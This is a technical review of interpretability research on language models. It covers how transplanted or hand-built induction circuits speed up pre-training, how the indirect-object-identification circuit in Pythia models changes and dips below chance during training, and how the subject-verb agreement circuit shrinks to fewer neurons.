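The experiment builds on pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on other, often artificial, data before ordinary pre-training. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on Shuffle-Dyck, a formal language of brackets in which every opening bracket must close but pairs may cross, as in ( { ) }. With this phase, the model reached the same loss using 1.1 billion tokens in total instead of 1.63 billion, a 33 per cent reduction.

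Fittschen and colleagues call the two phases stage A and stage B, and the model produced by stage A the donor. Their model has 127 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. They trained donors on up to 100 million words of English, German or Turkish, on Shuffle-Dyck, and on English text with every word replaced by its part-of-speech tag. Stage B always used new English text, up to 300 million words. The baseline skipped stage A and started from random weights.

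Between the stages, the researchers replaced the tokenizer and randomly reinitialized the embeddings and output layer. This erased whatever the donor model had stored about particular tokens and kept only its attention heads and MLP layers. An induction circuit can survive this reset because it depends on whether two tokens are the same, not on what they mean.

Performance is measured by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 70 is about as uncertain as if it were picking among 70 equally likely tokens. After 10 million words of stage B, the best English donor lowered perplexity by 45 per cent, the best Turkish donor by 37 and the best German donor by 35. Part-of-speech tags lowered it by 20 per cent and Shuffle-Dyck by 11. Since German and Turkish did nearly as well as English, most of the benefit can't come from knowledge of English. However, a donor trained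 in stage A on only one million English words raised perplexity by 27 per cent, and nobody has explained why.

### Where the heads form

Fittschen and colleagues looked for induction heads by feeding the model sequences of 128 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it gave on average more than 30 per cent of its attention to the token that had followed the current token the first time.

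They then trained the same random body (the heads and MLP layers) three times, changing only the embeddings, the order of the data and the tokenizer. Twelve heads became induction heads, each in only one run. With the English donor's body, three heads became induction heads in every run and a fourth in only some, giving an average Jaccard similarity of 0.83 between pairs of runs. The three shared heads had already been induction heads in the donor. The Shuffle-Dyck donor had no induction heads, and 19 different heads became induction heads across the three runs with its body, with an average similarity of 0.03.

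So the architecture and the body's initial weights don't fix where induction heads form, though they may influence it. In the small model that *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines, several pairs of heads compete to become the induction circuit, and which pair wins seems to depend partly on the initial size of weights outside that pair.

### Grafting and re-drawing

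Stable positions show that stage B reuses the donor's circuit, but not that the circuit produces the head start. Fittschen and colleagues tested whether it does, using two opposite interventions. Grafting copies chosen components from the English donor into an otherwise random model. Re-drawing gives the same components new random weights in the donor and leaves the rest unchanged. They then trained each altered model on 30 million words of English.

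At that point, median perplexity was 88.4 for the baseline and 70.9 for the full donor, a full gain of 17.5 points. A graft that reached 74.6 would achieve 79 per cent of that gain.

| Heads chosen | Gain when grafted alone (%) | Gain when grafted with layer 0 (%) | Gain left after re-drawing them alone (%) | Gain left after re-drawing them and layer 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 | 100 | 30 |
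| Both previous-token heads | 31 | 64 | 87 | 28 |
| All four induction heads | 19 | 39 | 71 | 14 |
| All six circuit heads | 15 | 79 | 59 | 6 |
| Six random heads | −12 | 37 | 97 | 28 |

Layer 0 and the six circuit heads together recover 79 per cent of the gain with only 7.7 per cent of the model's parameters. Most of those parameters are in layer 0, and the six heads hold about 1 per cent of the model's total. Six random heads from the same layers, grafted with layer 0, recover 37 per cent.

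Transplanting layer 0 alone gives 14 per cent and transplanting the six heads alone gives 15, but transplanting them together gives far more than the 29 per cent expected if their effects added up.

Most of the extra value comes from the previous-token heads. Layer 0 with the two previous-token heads reaches 64 per cent, while layer 0 with the four induction heads reaches 39, barely more than the 37 for layer 0 with six random heads. This makes sense because an induction head can't find its match without a previous-token head. Once the previous-token heads work, training can presumably add induction heads fairly quickly.

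When Fittschen and colleagues re-drew the six heads but kept layer 0, the donor retained 59 per cent of its gain, so those heads are far from indispensable. Re-drawing layer 0 alone left 30 per cent, but the loss of induction may not account for all of the damage, because every later layer in the donor had learned to use layer 0's output. The claim that the circuit is necessary holds for the whole set, whose removal leaves 6 per cent.

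Small differences in the table mean little, because perplexity ranged from 86.0 to 92.4 across the three baseline runs reported with the hand-built circuit, a spread of more than a third of the full gain. The −12 per cent for random heads is about two points of perplexity and could easily be noise.

### The constant signal from the first MLP layer

The six heads need layer 0 because of how this model represents position. It uses rotary position embeddings, which add no position information to the residual stream. They split each query and key into 32 pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by a fixed angle per token, so the match between a query and a key depends on both their content and the distance between them.

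A previous-token head has to attend one position back whatever the tokens are, so it needs a query and a key that don't vary with the text. The first MLP layer makes this possible by writing nearly the same vector into the residual stream at every position. If the head builds its query and key from that vector, its attention score depends only on the distance Δ:

score(Δ) = Σₚ Aₚ cos(θₚΔ − φₚ)

Here θₚ is the angle by which pair p rotates per token, Aₚ is the strength of the pair, and φₚ is a shift set by the head's weights. If φₚ equals θₚ, the term is largest at a distance of 1. For the fastest pair, which turns one radian per token, the cosine is then 1 for the previous token, 0.54 for the current token and the token two back, and −0.42 for the token three back. The slowest pairs barely turn over such short distances. In the donor, they lower every position's score by about the same amount,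 which leaves only the previous token's score clearly above zero.

Ablations in the donor support this account. Zeroing the first MLP layer's output reduced the main previous-token head's score from 0.99 to 0.03 and an induction head's from 0.70 to 0.03. Replacing that output with its average, which keeps only the constant part, gave scores of 1.00 and 0.80. A previous-token head grafted without layer 0 therefore depends on a constant signal that no component in the random model supplies.

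The circuit depends heavily on one component, but the constant it needs from that component is spread across hundreds of neurons. About 132 of the layer's 2,688 neurons provide half of the constant, and it takes 649 to provide 90 per cent.

### A circuit written by hand

Grafted weights might contain something useful about language besides the circuit. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit directly into a randomly initialised model. They ran the donor on random tokens to measure statistics such as how strongly its MLP neurons align with a common direction, but copied none of its weights. They also kept the overall scale of the random weights.

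Three heads in layer 0 copy the current token's identity into one fixed 64-dimensional part of the residual stream. Two previous-token heads use the constant added by the first MLP layer to attend one position back, and copy the token identity stored there into a second 64-dimensional part. Four induction heads in later layers attend to an earlier position whose second part matches the current token's first part, then copy the token at that position. Before any training, these four heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the random-token test.

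After 30 million words of English, this model's median perplexity was 70.5, against 70.9 for the full donor. This is 102 per cent of the gain, but the individual runs overlap, so the two models performed about equally well. It's unclear why the hand-built circuit did better than the graft, which used the donor's own weights.

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, asked whether one could write such structure directly into a model's initial weights instead of generating millions of training examples. This is possible for one mechanism, the induction circuit.

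### Why the advantage fades

The hand-built circuit gives the model a skill that the baseline later learns on its own. In a single run of 100 million words, the English donor's advantage peaked at about 30 per cent, while only the donor-based model had induction heads. The baseline formed its own induction heads between 15 and 30 million words, and the advantage then shrank to about 4 per cent by the end of the run. In separate runs of 300 million words, the advantage was 0.8 per cent, which is within noise.

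Fifteen to 30 million words is about 21 to 42 million tokens, whereas the smaller Pythia models form induction heads after 1 to 4 billion tokens. But each training step here covers about 16,000 tokens, compared with 2.1 million in Pythia, so the number of steps is similar, at roughly 1,300 to 2,600 here and 500 to 1,900 in Pythia.

By contrast, the Shuffle-Dyck donor's advantage peaked at about 15 per cent before any model had induction heads, then fell to about 5 per cent and stayed there until the end of the 100-million-word run. After 300 million words, one Shuffle-Dyck donor reached a perplexity of 32.2, compared with 32.9 for the English donor and 33.2 for the baseline. The other four Shuffle-Dyck donors ended between 33.0 and 33.5, so the evidence for a lasting benefit comes from a single donor.

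Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, also found that gains from artificial data fade. When they added stage A to a fixed amount of English, it helped at 50 and 100 million tokens, but the gain disappeared by a billion if the baseline had well-chosen initial weights. In another test, changing only the scale of the initial embeddings improved the baseline by 9 per cent and erased a 5.4 per cent advantage. A better-initialised baseline might therefore shrink the early advantage in Fittschen and colleagues' experiment too. The scale of the initial weights wouldn't explain why the hand-built circuit works, since the circuit has the same scale as the random weights around it.

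Chance also plays a large part. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) ran 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer three times each with their smallest models. Twenty combinations gave a gain in all three runs, six gave a loss in all three, and the other 22 were mixed.

The main evidence for a lasting benefit comes from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), which used grids of symbols that evolve by random local rules as first-stage data. A three-billion-parameter model kept an advantage of about 6 per cent in perplexity throughout training on 98 billion tokens of English. Stern and colleagues erased the advantage from the same kind of data, but in a model of 400 million parameters trained on 9 billion tokens, so their result doesn't show whether the larger model's advantage could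 also be erased.

### Transplanting whole types of layer

Earlier experiments moved all the attention layers or all the MLP layers at once. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained two-layer transformers on data generated by simple rules. They then kept the attention layers, the MLP layers or both, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained the model on a new task. In one task, the input is 30 pairs of a marker and a value, followed by a repeat of one marker. The model must output that marker's value, which is what an induction circuit does. Without the first phase, accuracy on this task was 11 per cent.

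| First-phase data | Both kept (%) | Attention only (%) | MLP only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 19 | 99 | 7 |
| Removing duplicates | 19 | 89 | 8 |
| Nested brackets of four types | 98 | 12 | 9 |

After training on copying, the attention layers contained what the task needed, and the old MLP layers interfered. When the training task was brackets, neither type of layer helped without the other, much like the six heads and layer 0. But transferring whole layer types can't identify the signal that connects them.

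Jiang and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. Shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes, cut accuracy on this task from 99 to 17 per cent. Transferring just the three heads with the most narrowly focused attention worked about as well as transferring all eight. Forcing three heads in an untrained model to focus as narrowly was much less effective, so what the heads attend to evidently matters.

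Transferring the MLP layers helped more than transferring the attention layers on ordinary English text, but less on pure computer code. That seems to conflict with the importance of six attention heads in Fittschen and colleagues' model, but the donors learned from very different data. Jiang and colleagues also used a GPT-2-style design, which adds position information to the residual stream, so its previous-token heads may not need a constant from an MLP layer. Lee and colleagues, who used Llama-style models, attribute most of the benefit of their cellular automata to the attention layers.

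### From the graft to ordinary pre-training

The graft and the hand-built circuit are much stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because they show that starting with a working induction circuit is enough to produce most of the early gain in this model. In ordinary pre-training, though, the circuit forms while every other component is also changing, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the improvement at that point comes from the circuit.

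A transplant between two checkpoints of the same run comes closer to ordinary pre-training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) copied the weights of one attention head from the end of training into early checkpoints of three Pythia models. This recovered 35 to 68 per cent of the later improvement on the two-name task. The experiment tests what the head's final weights do in a partly trained network, but not how having the head early would affect later learning, which Fittschen and colleagues measured.

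Their interventions cover one English donor, one architecture and one training length of about 42 million tokens. Pythia's full run is about 7,000 times as long. The donor's induction heads stayed in nearly the same places during stage B, but even the longest stage B lasted only about 420 million tokens. Xu found turnover in larger models over billions or trillions of tokens, so the two results don't conflict. Training a grafted model for that long would show whether the transplanted heads keep their role.

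## Indirect object identification across 300 billion tokens of training

Tigges and colleagues carried out the first long study of how circuits change during pre-training. They followed circuits in the Pythia models through all 300 billion tokens of training, far longer than the transplant experiments lasted. Attention heads joined and left the circuit that chooses between two names, but once the circuit had formed, it kept carrying out much the same steps. Research from 2026 covers the few billion tokens before the circuit formed, when the models prefer the wrong name.

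### How the circuit picks a name

In indirect object identification, a model must complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". A model can do this with a simple rule that notes all the names so far, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small implements this rule with groups of attention heads that work at different positions in the sentence.

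At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both groups write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream, although induction heads are better known for copying the next token.

At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) attend to the second "John". They pass both the position pointer stored there and the name "John" to the name movers' queries, which steers the name movers away from "John". The name movers give "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention on average and copy that name to the output. When Wang and colleagues built sentences in which the two signals disagreed, the position had more influence than the name.

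Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that the model already expects and that has appeared earlier in the text. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the right answer, "Mary", because the model already expects it. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help in Pythia. Both names are already likely when the heads act, and the heads lower the score of the more repeated one, "John".

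If the model works by discarding duplicate names, a second "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead did not increase errors.

Their 26-head circuit is still incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps between the two as large as 87 per cent of the normal logit difference.

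### Four tasks

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for small models.

| Task | Example | Right continuation | Corrupted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | "Mary gave" replaces "John gave" |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | A woman's name replaces "Paul" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number from 33 to 99 | The first year ends in 01 |
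| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" and other plural verbs | "key" replaces "keys" |

The score for the first two tasks is the logit difference between two words. The other two have several right and wrong answers, so the score is the total probability of the right ones minus that of the wrong ones. At every checkpoint of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to extract circuits that kept 80 per cent of the model's performance. They used 70 sentences for each of the first two tasks and 200 for each of the others.

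All the models except the smallest performed about equally well on the tasks by the end of training. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster either. On the two-name task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned about as fast as Pythia-160m.

### When the heads appear

Tigges and colleagues suspected that the speed limit arises because heads may need a certain amount of training to form, whatever the model's size. To test this, they scored every head in each circuit for several functions. For name movers, they took the residual vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer and passed it through the head's value and output weights. The copy score is the share of names that then appear among the top five predicted tokens. They also scored successor heads, which make "12" more likely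 after "11" or "Friday" more likely after "Thursday", and which help with the greater-than task.

In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, which agrees with earlier work. Successor heads appeared at about the same time, and the greater-than skill followed immediately. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in two-name performance. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period but at varying speeds.

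Pythia has only three public checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so the order of events within that period is uncertain. It is clearer that the events occur at similar points in training across model sizes, and Tigges and colleagues take this as support for the quantization model, in which networks learn skills in order of how often the training data require them.

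### Heads that change roles in Pythia-160m

Head L4H6, which Tigges and colleagues write as (4,6), began to behave as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head, L5H9, lost its function towards the end of training, just as L11H0 became a stronger successor head. Performance on the tasks stayed stable through both changes.

These are changes in functional scores, which don't measure how much a head contributes to the task. The combined successor score in the circuits eventually fell, while greater-than performance did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the task, each with more influence. They didn't ablate L5H9 and L11H0 before and after the apparent switch, so the evidence that one replaced the other is that their scores changed at matching times.

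L4H6 may have changed roles in the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the roles that a 2024 analysis assigned to heads in Pythia-160m. The list has L8H2, L8H10, L9H4 and L10H7 as name movers and L4H6 as an induction head. If it describes the end of training, L4H6 went from copying the answer to helping detect the repeated name. OLMoE's L6H1 similarly changed from an induction head to a duplicate-token head.

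### Testing whether the algorithm survived

To find out whether the two-name circuit still worked in the same way after such changes, Tigges and colleagues used path patching at one checkpoint after another. They measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected type:

share = (total effect of the expected heads) ÷ (total effect of all heads that could act at that step)

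If the absolute direct effects of all heads on the logit difference sum to 5, and the name movers and copy-suppression heads account for 3.5 of that, their share is 70 per cent. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a head that pushes towards the wrong answer also adds to the total.

Working backwards from the output, they calculated what share of the direct effect on the output came from name movers and copy-suppression heads, what share of the effect on the name movers came from S-inhibition heads, and what share of the effect on the S-inhibition heads came from induction and duplicate-token heads. They reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so a new name mover could replace an old one without lowering these shares, but a switch to an unknown mechanism would lower them.

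The first share stayed above 70 per cent and the others were generally above 50. None changed sharply when individual heads changed roles. All the models used name movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads, but only the models larger than Pythia-160m had duplicate-token heads in their circuits.

This is good evidence that the broad sequence of steps survives, although the tests are not equally strict. A head counted as an S-inhibition head only if ablating its position signal reduced the logit difference, drew the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and drew it towards "John". For the last share, a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, followed by a manual look at its attention. Many heads could meet that standard by chance, and Tigges and colleagues give no comparison with random heads. A share of just over 50 per cent also means that heads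 of unknown function account for nearly half of the effect.

A model can perform the task without this algorithm. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained a one-layer model with two heads and no MLP layers on a symbolic version of the task, and it reached perfect accuracy. The task alone therefore doesn't explain why Pythia models of different sizes use the same algorithm. But those models share their training data and architecture, so the finding may not extend to other model families.

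### The same task in other model families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared the final versions of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. The changes below are in percentage points. The brackets show the average change for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

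| Model | Accuracy before ablation (%) | Five name-mover heads | Five S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4 | +7 (+2.7) | −33 (−4.4) |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8 | −17 (−9.6) | −32 (−6.6) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6 | −18 (−0.5) | +1 (−10.6) |

Ablating the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy even more, by 82 points, but slightly improved OLMo's. Xu concludes that the two models rely mainly on different types of head.

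The models may differ less than they appear to. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads didn't change its top prediction, but it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads do help to separate the names. In Pythia, ablating the name movers alone did no harm, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads caused a 53-point drop and reversed the preference. All three models seem to use some of the same steps but rely on each to very different degrees. Xu also selected name movers by their attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues required them to copy names, so the two sets of heads may not match.

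### Self-repair

Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance stable while heads change. In self-repair, other components compensate for a missing one within a single run of the model, without any change in its weights. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, while the rest attended to both names or mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues guess that GPT-2 acquired these backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

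Copy suppression can also dampen the effect of a change in the name movers. Suppose the name movers raise the score of "Mary" by 3 and a copy-suppression head removes a third of that, leaving 2. If the name movers weaken and contribute only 1.5, the head removes 0.5, leaving 1, so the score falls by 1 instead of 1.5.

Self-repair could allow a head to drift away from its role during training. If other heads compensate immediately, the loss hardly rises and training does little to restore the old head. Pythia-1B's response to the joint ablation is consistent with self-repair, but nobody has shown that self-repair explains the handovers in Pythia-160m. Ordinary learning could also produce them by strengthening one head as another weakens. Removing L4H6 from a checkpoint shortly before 30 billion tokens would help distinguish the two explanations. Under self-repair, the other name movers should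 compensate without further training.

### Overlap and size

Tigges and colleagues also measured the Jaccard similarity between the set of nodes in each checkpoint's circuit and the sets from earlier checkpoints. They smoothed the results by giving each new value a weight of one half. Circuits in larger models were more similar across checkpoints and had fewer sudden drops in similarity, while those in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models were the most volatile. Even so, the pronoun circuit changed substantially late in training.

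Smoothing understates turnover. If the similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.4 at one checkpoint, the smoothed value falls only to 0.6. The unsmoothed comparison with the final circuit shows components entering and leaving the circuit throughout training, while similarity gradually rises. The rise was smoother when Tigges and colleagues compared circuits by their edges, weighted by importance, instead of by their nodes. Much of the turnover therefore probably involves weak connections near the cut-off, where small errors in the EAP-IG scores can change which components are included.

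Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of nodes was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for the two-name task and for agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Pythia has only six model sizes in this range, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and only the greater-than result would be.

Larger models usually have more attention heads, so a circuit with more nodes doesn't necessarily take up a larger share of the model. But head count doesn't always rise with parameter count. Pythia-1B has only 128 heads, compared with 384 in Pythia-410M.

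The circuits of heads and MLP layers needed to keep 80 per cent of performance showed no consistent trend in size over training. Some stayed about the same size and others fluctuated widely, with no clear pattern by model or task. The tasks therefore apparently did not grow to depend on fewer heads and layers, though the agreement circuit does shrink when researchers trace it through individual neurons.

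### A dip below chance

The path-patching tests began only once all the expected types of head had appeared in the circuit. Just before that point in training, the models do worse than guessing. *Detection Without Suppression*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports this dip in 15 training runs across two model families and three model sizes. Nine of the runs use a different random seed, data order or set of initial weights.

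In a longer follow-up paper, Dahiya and Blondin report that Pythia-160m's accuracy was lowest at step 2,000, after 4.2 billion tokens, when it preferred "Mary" in only 31.7 per cent of their sentences. By step 3,000, accuracy was above 50 per cent again. The model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.96 at step 3,000, so the dip wasn't part of a general decline.

At the low point, the model gave "John" a probability of 2.4 per cent and "Mary" 1.2 per cent. In nearly 99 per cent of the sentences, its top prediction was neither name. The accuracy figure therefore compares two unlikely answers and doesn't mean the model would usually write "John".

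### Detecting the repetition

*Detection Without Suppression* used a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the model's activations, to test whether the model already represented that "John" had occurred before. At a checkpoint where the model's accuracy on the task was 41 per cent, the probe detected repeated names with 99 per cent accuracy from the residual vector at the second "John".

That result is only limited evidence that the model had learned to detect repetition but not to use it, because a probe reached about 89 per cent on a model with random weights. Even untrained attention heads mix traces of earlier tokens into later positions, and the probe can presumably learn to pick out a match. Training added only about 10 percentage points, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

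Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the model used this signal by subtracting the probe's direction from the residual vector at the second "John". Accuracy fell from 31.7 to 29.0 per cent, and to 23.0 per cent when they subtracted four times as much, whereas it should have risen if the signal caused the wrong preference. Subtracting random directions made almost no difference. The signal may therefore have helped the model slightly, but too weakly to overcome its preference for "John".

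### The patching effect that changes sign

Both papers also replaced the whole residual vector at the second "John" with the vector from the same position in a sentence that has a different name there. In *Detection Without Suppression*, this raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after recovery. Information at that position therefore hurt performance during the dip but helped later.

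As a control, the paper patched another position and found an effect of exactly 0.000. Any position before the second "John" would give this result, because the two sentences are identical up to there and the model processes text from left to right. Dahiya and Blondin used a stronger control, replacing the vectors at other positions with random ones. The effects were large, but none changed sign between the low point and the end of training.

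The figures also show that the change of sign follows closely from the change in behaviour. Patching moved the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.20 at the low point and from 3.79 to −0.33 at the end of training. In both cases, the patched model gave the two names nearly equal logits. The experiment shows that the early error and the later skill both depend on the second "John", but patching in a random vector there had almost the same effect as patching in the other name's vector, so the experiment can't show what information the model uses from that position.

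Pythia-410M already performed the greater-than task above chance at step 1,000, but the effect of patching the starting year reversed after that. Patching improved the model's score at step 1,000 and reduced it at the end of training. A comparable test on subject–verb agreement found a small positive effect throughout training.

### Whether the algorithm is the same before and after

During the dip, the models seem to copy names without discarding duplicates. Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 heads in Pythia-160m that contributed to the error. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80, enough to remove the preference for "John". When they replaced only the value vectors that these heads read at the first "John" with those of another name, the heads promoted that name instead, which shows that they copy whatever name they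 read.

"John" has an advantage under such a rule because it occurs twice. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second "John" with a third name, accuracy rose from 31 to 50 per cent, as expected if the model copies names without identifying which one to leave out. They found no extra boost for a matching pair of names, since two mentions of "John" raised its score by less than the sum of their separate effects.

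L4H6 is one of the five heads that wrote "John" most strongly at the low point, which is about when Tigges and colleagues first classified it as a name mover. The two findings are compatible because the copy score tests whether a head copies the name it attends to, not whether it attends to the right one. L5H9, Tigges and colleagues' main successor head, wrote "John" more strongly than any other head.

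Two of the four name movers listed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, L8H2 and L10H7, also belong to the set of 21. Chance would give an overlap of about 0.6 heads, so this is weak evidence that the model kept some of its copying heads and learned to steer them. Dahiya and Blondin's finding that the whole set later became helpful also supports this.

The suppression step developed later. Dahiya and Blondin found that, at the end of training, removing head L8H9 weakened the right answer more than removing any other head. L8H9 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score directly, much as a copy-suppression head does. The share of its attention on the second "John" rose from less than 1 per cent at the low point to 85 per cent a thousand steps later.

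The early L8H9 differed from the later one in more than strength. Multiplying its output by 16 at the low point raised accuracy only from 31.7 to 36.3 per cent, whereas giving the head its final weights raised it to 68.7 per cent. The model could already copy names, but it had not yet developed the suppression that makes copying useful for this task, so it didn't use the same complete algorithm before and after the dip. The stability that Tigges and colleagues found applies to the period after recovery.

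Once suppression had formed, the size of the model's preference for the correct name came to depend heavily on one head, L8H9. At the end of training, replacing this head's output with its average cut the logit difference by 70 per cent, but the model still chose the right name 78 per cent of the time. The corresponding heads in the 410-million- and one-billion-parameter models accounted for 57 and 49 per cent of the logit difference, and without them the models still chose correctly 90 and 99 per cent of the time. *Detection Without Suppression* reports that S-inhibition heads eventually contribute 10.8 times as much as name movers. If Pythia has backup name movers like those in GPT-2, that ratio understates how much the model depends on copying.

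It is unclear why copying develops first. Suppression may be of little use until the model already copies in cases where it shouldn't, or copying may be useful more often in the training text. Dahiya and Blondin trained small transformers on sequences of three symbols in which the right answer was usually the last symbol, but was the middle one whenever the first and last matched. All ten runs dipped below chance on the rarer rule, so common copying with rare exceptions is enough to produce a dip. Two small models they trained on ordinary web text also developed a preference for the repeated name, but neither later developed a strong preference for the right one.

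## Subject-verb agreement, where the circuit shrinks after the skill is learned

Tigges and colleagues saw no consistent change in the size of their circuits during training, but they counted whole attention heads and MLP layers. An MLP layer can stay in a circuit while the number of its neurons doing the work falls from hundreds to a few dozen. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) counted the neurons behind subject-verb agreement. In eight of eleven training runs, the number of neurons needed to control the verb fell more than tenfold after the model had learned agreement.

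### The sentences and the models

"The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". These openings are a minimal pair because they differ only in the number of the subject. "Cabinet" is a distractor, since a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is" both times.

The test sentences are about people, such as "The guard near the doctors". Yao and colleagues built them from 16 subjects and six prepositions, with equal numbers of singular and plural distractors. They compared the probabilities of "is", "was" and "has" with those of "are", "were" and "have". They used 400 sentence pairs to find components and another 192 to test them. A pair counts as correct only if the model ranks the right verb higher in both sentences, so a model that always ranks "is" higher scores zero, not 50 per cent.

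The study covers one training run of Pythia-1B and ten of Pythia-410M. Nine of the ten come from *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the original run with new random seeds that changed the initial weights and the order of the training text.

Each MLP layer in Pythia-1B expands the residual vector from 2,048 numbers to 8,192, applies the nonlinear function GELU to each number, and projects the result back to 2,048. Each of the 8,192 values is one neuron, so the model's 16 layers have about 131,000 neurons.

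### Measuring control over the verb

All the measurements start from the agreement gap, which compares the probabilities of the two verbs:

G = average of log [p(verb that fits the original) ÷ p(verb that fits the twin)]

At the end of training, Pythia-1B has a gap of 3.48 on the original sentences, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. On the twins, the gap is −3.48 because the other verb is right.

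To test whether a set of components is necessary, Yao and colleagues replace its activations with their averages and measure how much of the gap disappears. To test whether it is sufficient, they replace its activations with those from the twin sentence and measure how far the gap moves towards the twin's:

necessity = (G_original − G_averaged) ÷ G_original

sufficiency = (G_original − G_swapped) ÷ (G_original − G_twin)

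For the small circuit eventually isolated in Pythia-1B, averaging cuts the gap from 3.48 to 0.76. The necessity is therefore 2.72/3.48, or 78 per cent. Swapping takes the gap to −2.29, so the model now gives the wrong verb about ten times the probability of the right one. The sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83 per cent.

A set that is sufficient in this sense can steer the verb without being faithful, because the rest of the model keeps running normally. Yao and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness because it is hard to define what lies outside a single head or neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did measure it for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that about 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

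### Ranking neurons by relevance patching

Intervening on every neuron at every checkpoint would take too long, so Yao and colleagues first ranked the neurons by relevance patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, which is attribution patching with a modified backward pass.

GELU multiplies its input x by a gate, Φ(x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. At x = −0.75, the output is −0.17 but the slope is almost zero, so an ordinary gradient gives almost no credit to the components that feed the neuron. Relevance patching holds the gate at its current value, so the neuron just multiplies its input by 0.23. It also holds the attention weights and the normalisation layers' scaling factors constant, which makes these steps linear in the backward pass.

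The improvement can be dramatic. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large on the two-name task, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation with real patching of 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Arora and colleagues extended the method to single neurons, and Yao and colleagues score each neuron n by

score(n) = average of vₙ · ∂G/∂vₙ

where vₙ is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and the gradient comes from the modified backward pass. A positive score means that the neuron pushes towards the right verb.

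Yao and colleagues use the ranking only to choose candidate neurons, which they then test with real interventions. Their main count, k₅₀, is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons at the subject's position that reaches 50 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency. To save time, they test only powers of two and interpolate between them. If 32 neurons reached 46 per cent and 64 reached 56 per cent, the estimate would be 42. Small differences in k₅₀ therefore mean little. A poor ranking also inflates the count, because it places useful neurons low on the list.

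### The count falls while accuracy holds

Up to step 512, every model got less than 2 per cent of the pairs right, because they all preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, after 4.2 billion tokens, median accuracy in the ten 410M runs was 96.9 per cent, and Pythia-1B reached 99.0 per cent. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 91.7 and 94.8 per cent, although the agreement gap was slightly larger than at step 2,000.

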